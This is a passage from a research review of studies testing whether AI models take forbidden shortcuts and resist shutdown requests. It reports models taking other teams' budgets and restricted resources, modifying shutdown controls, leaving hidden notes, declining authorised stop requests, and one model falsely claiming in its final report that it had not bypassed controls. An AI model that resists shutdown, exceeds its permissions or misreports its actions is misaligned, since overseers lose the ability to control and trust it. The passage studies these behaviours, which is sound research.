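| Taking resources | another team's cloud budget*; a restricted financial reserve; a computing account assigned to somebody else |
| Interfering with shutdown or cost controls | a virtual machine due for removal*; a training run due to be stopped |
| Other | a software rollout during maintenance*; hidden notes for future sessions |

Each task had eight versions, which varied whether policy forbade the shortcut, whether anyone was monitoring, how high the stakes were, whether the official procedure worked, and whether the shortcut was useful. Each model ran each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of those. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

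The models took the shortcut much more often when it was useful. They took it in 4 of 210 baseline runs, but in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Where policy allowed the shortcut, the reported percentages imply 17 cases in 210 when it helped with the task and 1 when it didn't. Describing the task as critical had no effect on the rate. The difference that usefulness made fits an instrumental explanation better than a preference for resources or for staying on, since such a preference should also appear when the shortcut doesn't help. Because policy allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases, the overall rate of 5.1% doesn't measure disobedience alone.

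Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Each task supplied a goal and a shortcut that served it, whereas the thesis is about means that serve many different final goals. They also found final reports that contradicted the model's actions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had avoided bypassing the shutdown controls, although it had earlier modified them. This is one reason not to rely on models' statements about what they would do, such as those GPT-4o made in its conversation with Thorstad.

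### Tests of shutdown requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured compliance with requests to stop on a much larger scale. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of programming and computer work and observed how a model responded. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. The models could check a signature to see whether the request came from an authorised operator. Seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each of 150 recordings gave 63,000 tests.

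The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Earlier runs, which left out the signature check, had very different results. The table gives the Terminal-Bench figures and the number of times each model wrongly stopped for an unauthorised request.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
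|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking. Qwen and Fable 5 often carried on when they could not check a request to stop, but they also almost never stopped for one they should have ignored. A similar ambiguity arose in an earlier dispute. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues reported high rates of shutdown sabotage by models working on simple maths problems, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda then showed that unclear instructions could explain much of the behaviour.

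Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons that models gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request seemed suspicious (38.6%), followed by the priority of the task (22.0%). The priority of the task was the most common reason on SWE-chat (25.8%), while about half the responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. None of the named categories concerns survival or keeping power, but these are only stated reasons, and up to 17.1% of them fall into a leftover category.

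Comparing the six messages gives mild evidence that shutdown avoidance is instrumental. By the earlier formula, an agent has a reason to prevent a shutdown only if it expects to achieve more by continuing or has a separate aversion, k, to being off. A message that the task has been cancelled removes most of what the agent could achieve by continuing, but would not change k. This message produced the lowest rate of non-compliance of the six in all three settings. The evidence is only mild because the messages also differ in tone and in how plainly they ask the model to stop, and because a request from a human overseer produced the lowest rate instead in the runs without a signature check.

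### Whether the two behaviours go together

In *Instrumental Choices*, the two behaviours go together to some extent. The two Gemini models took shortcuts more often than the other eight models as a group in all seven tasks, so the models that most often took resources also most often interfered with shutdown. But the same holds for hidden notes and maintenance rules, which suggests a general readiness to take shortcuts. The number of cases also varied widely between tasks of the same type. Three tasks, including the cloud budget and the virtual machine, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The remaining 13 came from the other four tasks: the other two resource tasks, the training run and the hidden notes.

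The shutdown measure is also imprecise. In the training-run task, a piece of work was about to stop, not the model itself. The score for the virtual machine included forged submissions, and when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had the positive cases reviewed, three showed no shutdown-related shortcut. They mention one other study of both self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic settings. In that study, Hopman and colleagues (2026) found low rates of such behaviour, which rose sharply when prompts encouraged the model to act as an independent agent.

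Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first in a preview version. It took shortcuts in 16.7% of runs in *Instrumental Choices*, nearly the highest rate of the ten models. Yet Biyani and colleagues found that it disobeyed authorised requests to stop in no more than 1.1% of tests in any setting, and it was the model most easily stopped by an unauthorised request. A model can evidently be willing to take resources or tamper with controls for the sake of a task and still be willing to stop when told. The first study put an obstacle in the way of finishing the task, while the second gave the model a direct request to stop, so the contrast may be due as much to the situations as to the model. *ShutdownMod* doesn't measure the acquisition of power or resources.

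The orbit theorems concern what is optimal under different goals, so they would still hold if the two behaviours were completely uncorrelated in trained models. A perfect correlation would not support them either, because ten models trained by similar methods are not a random sample of possible goals. The tests can, however, provide evidence about the assumption that training picks a goal evenly from those that fit. Taken at face value, Krakovna and Kramar's fraction of n/(n + 1) implies that nearly all agents with many alternatives will avoid shutdown, while most models in *ShutdownMod* stopped when an authorised operator asked. But their theorem requires shutdown to be new to the agent and impossible to undo. Developers may well have trained these models on requests to stop, and a request in these tests ends a single session, after which the same model can be started again.
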